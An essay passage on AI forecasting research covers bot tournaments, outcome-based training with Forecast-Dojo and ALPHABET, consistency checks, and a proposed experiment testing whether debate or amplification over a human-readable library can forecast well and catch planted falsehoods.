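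The software built around a model affects how well it forecasts. After a tournament in autumn 2025, Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded that the design of this software matters much more when everyone uses frontier models. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of the bots that Metaculus runs with a standard prompt reached the top ten. Adding more bots to a team doesn't always help, though. In summer, the team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

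These systems resemble amplification in form, but in amplification the overseer judges whether a split or an answer is good, while developers in a tournament keep whatever raises the score. They would keep a rule as odd as the first-letter rule if it improved the forecasts, even if nobody found it believable.

The leaderboards also can't show whether debate improves forecasts. The AIA supervisor looks for disagreements, but its agents never answer one another, and xAI's system ranks near the top without a supervisor. A controlled test would give the same models the same articles and computing budget, and have them forecast with and without exchanging arguments. It would need to include different models as well as copies of one, because the mix of models seemed to matter in the AI panels that Carro and colleagues tested.

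### Training on outcomes

To train a forecaster on outcomes, developers need many resolved questions and a way to keep the answers hidden from the model. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides both, using 1,568 events from the betting site Polymarket and 18.8 million dated news articles. It replays each event at several dates. At each date, the model can run calculations and search and read articles published by then, but it has no access to the market price. Researchers can score the forecast immediately, then rerun the same date with another model.

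Research tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 models tested. On these questions, most of which have several possible answers, spreading the probability evenly scores 0.771. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from 0.650 without tools to 0.554 with them, and to 0.546 when it could also carry notes from one date to the next. The market scored 0.498. Traders may have had information that wasn't in the news archive, which may explain some of the gap.

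In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this environment to train a smaller model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 1,028 of the events. The reward was the negative Brier score, with a penalty for badly formatted answers or tool calls. On later events, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, close to that of a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On FutureX, it improved from 0.612 to 0.528.

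Ye and colleagues then separated better research from better judgement. They gave several other models the articles that the original and trained models had found, and had them forecast without searching further. The trained model's articles improved the scores by 0.011 to 0.016. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. It was still 0.035 better with no articles, so over half of the improvement in judgement didn't depend on reading the news. Training seems to have taught the model general habits for judging how likely things are. Those habits are in its weights, where nobody can read them, and a library could only contain them if they were put into words.

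Rewarding accuracy also takes more care than it seems to. A widely used training method samples several forecasts for one question, compares each score with the group's average, and divides the difference by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose the heart failure patient's true chance of returning is 31%, and the model's forecasts are all close to 31%. Their scores vary about 2.2 times as much if the patient returns as they do if the patient stays home, because 0.69/0.31 ≈ 2.2. Dividing by the spread therefore gives returns too little weight. Using the formula in *ALPHABET*, training would pull the model towards this forecast:

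(0.31/0.69) / (0.31/0.69 + 0.69/0.31) ≈ 17%

The pull gets stronger as the forecasts fall. At 17%, the pull would be towards 8%. Leaving out the division removes this bias, and in the experiments it improved the probabilities while the share of correct top answers stayed about the same.

Training on outcomes avoids one danger of training on a judge's approval, which is that an authoritative style can earn reward even when the forecast is wrong. But AlphaBet's reward doesn't depend on whether a person would accept the reasoning. That is reasonable for events that resolve in weeks. Christiano's proposal is meant for questions where forecasts can't be checked against outcomes.

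### Questions that outcomes settle too late

Some outcomes arrive too late to be useful for testing forecasts. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on long-term dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall. Those results are weak evidence about who is right about the rest of the century, since someone who predicts the next three years well might still misjudge the next fifty.

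A conditional question, such as "If the opposition wins the election, will the stock market crash?", can be scored only if its condition is met. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers there expected the systems to improve gradually at conditional questions and thought that in November 2026 they were still worse at them than top superforecasters. The institute was preparing a new test.

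A conditional forecast can be correct without showing what a decision would cause. Voters may elect the opposition because the economy is already weak. A crash is then more likely if the opposition wins, although the victory doesn't cause it. The hospital's library could mislead in the same way. If doctors give a new drug mainly to their sickest patients, the library's claim that patients on the drug have 1.5 times the odds of returning may be accurate and useful for forecasting. But a doctor who stopped prescribing the drug because of that claim could be making a mistake.

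A forecaster can try to address this by adding the other relevant facts as conditions. Ten yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to forecast but not for an AI. The quality of the forecasts still depends on which facts the forecaster chooses. Researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to check causal forecasts directly. They can load a saved game, change one thing, and play it many times to see what difference the change makes. The real world is harder to predict, but the game can at least show whether a system distinguishes causes from coincidences.

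Even short-term forecasts of AI progress have done badly. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so a single miss is much weaker evidence of a flaw than a series of misses in the same direction, though some experts don't think there is a special problem. The misses are also a reason to be wary of human priors, because people who found rapid progress implausible would probably have marked down a library that predicted it.

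### Probabilities that contradict each other

One test doesn't have to wait for outcomes. A consistency check asks a system several related questions and compares the answers with the rules of probability. Suppose a system gives these forecasts:

- a 30% chance that the central bank will cut interest rates next month;
- a 60% chance of a recession within a year if it does;
- a 20% chance of a recession if it doesn't;
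- when asked separately, a 50% chance of a recession.

The first three forecasts imply a different answer to the last question:

0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 32%

If the system were willing to bet at its own odds, a trader could profit from the contradiction. The trader sells the system a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if there is a recession. The trader then buys two tickets from the system that also pay $1 each, one for 18 cents on a recession with a rate cut and one for 14 cents on a recession without a cut. If a recession comes, the trader pays out $1 and collects $1. If it doesn't, none of the tickets pays. Either way, the trader keeps the 18 cents left from the 50 after buying the two tickets.

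The check works as well for forecasts about 2100 as for forecasts about next month, and computers can run it on thousands of questions. It is similar to Irving's proposal to sample statements from across the library and see whether their probabilities add up, but less demanding. However, a failed check shows only that at least one of the four numbers is wrong. The system could pass by lowering the last forecast to 32%, even if the true chance is 10%.

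Forecasts drawn from one library could pass the consistency check and still all be wrong, because a false entry would shift every related forecast in the same direction. The first-letter rule for bills is also perfectly consistent. Passing the check also doesn't show what causes what. For example, a recession may be more likely after a rate cut because central banks cut rates when the economy is weakening. Passing is therefore only weak evidence for a system, though failing is strong evidence against it.

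### An experiment with a library

No result described so far shows whether people can forecast better through a library they can't read in full. An experiment could test this by giving three forecasters the same past data:

- *A directly trained model* learns from past questions and their outcomes, as AlphaBet did.
- *A library with amplification or debate* uses the same base model. A search writes the library from the same past questions, while people with AI help judge how plausible it is. The researchers then freeze it, and people forecast new questions with assistants or debaters who can quote only from the library and the facts of the case.
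- *A person with search* is an experienced forecaster who has a few hours per question and can search the same past data.

An archive like Forecast-Dojo's would work well for this test. The base model's training would have to end before the first event, and nobody would see market prices. Both AI methods would get the same computing budget, and all three forecasters would get the same articles about each new question. The library might have 10,000 pages of 500 words. No judge could read that much for one forecast, but ten people could divide it among themselves and read it all in about 33 hours each. After the experiment, they could check whether the assistants or debaters had missed anything important.

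The new questions should include some of a familiar kind and some of a different kind. For example, the past questions might be about elections, sport and company results, and the new kinds about court rulings, epidemics and scientific discoveries. Researchers could also replay games of Freeciv to get causal questions whose answers they can measure. The comparison on the new kinds matters most, because the human prior is supposed to help there.

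The test would need hundreds of questions. If two forecasters typically differ by 20 percentage points on questions with a true chance near 50%, luck shifts the difference between their Brier scores by about 0.2 on each question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.02, researchers would need about 800 questions of each kind. People couldn't answer that many, but with 100 questions the researchers would have about the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.06. They could also give those 100 questions to a team of professionals, who would be harder to beat than one person.

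In the second part of the experiment, the researchers would insert 50 plausible but false entries into a copy of the library. They would add the same falsehoods to the direct model's training data and to the archive that the person searches. Average accuracy is a poor measure of the damage. Zhang and Stadie found that false reports can change a system's forecasts while barely changing its average accuracy, because some of the changes happen to improve the forecasts. The researchers should therefore compare each forecast with the one made from clean data. They could then detect a shift, such as from 31% to 38%, without waiting for hundreds of outcomes.

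Researchers should also count false alarms. Suppose the library has 10,000 pages with one entry each, and 50 of the entries are false. If the assistants or debaters flag 80% of the false entries and 5% of the true ones, they will flag 40 false entries and almost 500 true ones, so only about 7% of the flagged entries will be false. A judge who learned to distrust every flagged entry would mostly be rejecting true ones.

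Two further comparisons would show why the method worked or failed. In the first, a single assistant would consult the library without debating an opponent or splitting up questions, to measure what debate or amplification adds. In the second, the researchers would replace relevant passages in the library with different ones and see whether the forecasts changed. If they didn't, the forecasters would be relying on knowledge from outside the library.

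| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The library matches the direct model on familiar questions and beats it on new kinds | Strong support for the proposal |
| The library matches the direct model on both | The human prior adds no accuracy here, but forecasts may be easier to inspect |
| The library beats the person and clearly loses to the direct model on both | The method helps people but doesn't meet Christiano's standard |
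| Judges catch most planted falsehoods that affect their forecasts, with few false alarms | Support for using debate or amplification to check the library |
| Judges approve forecasts that rest on planted falsehoods | Evidence against the proposal, even if average accuracy is high |
| Forecasts stay the same after relevant passages change | The library isn't supplying the knowledge, so accurate forecasts don't count in its favour |

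A good result with 10,000 pages might not carry over to two billion. The researchers could look for a trend by repeating the experiment with libraries of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pages. If accuracy rises with the size of the library and judges keep catching the same share of planted falsehoods, it would make sense to build a larger one. If judges catch a smaller share as the library grows, the method is likely to fail long before the library contains everything a large network can learn.
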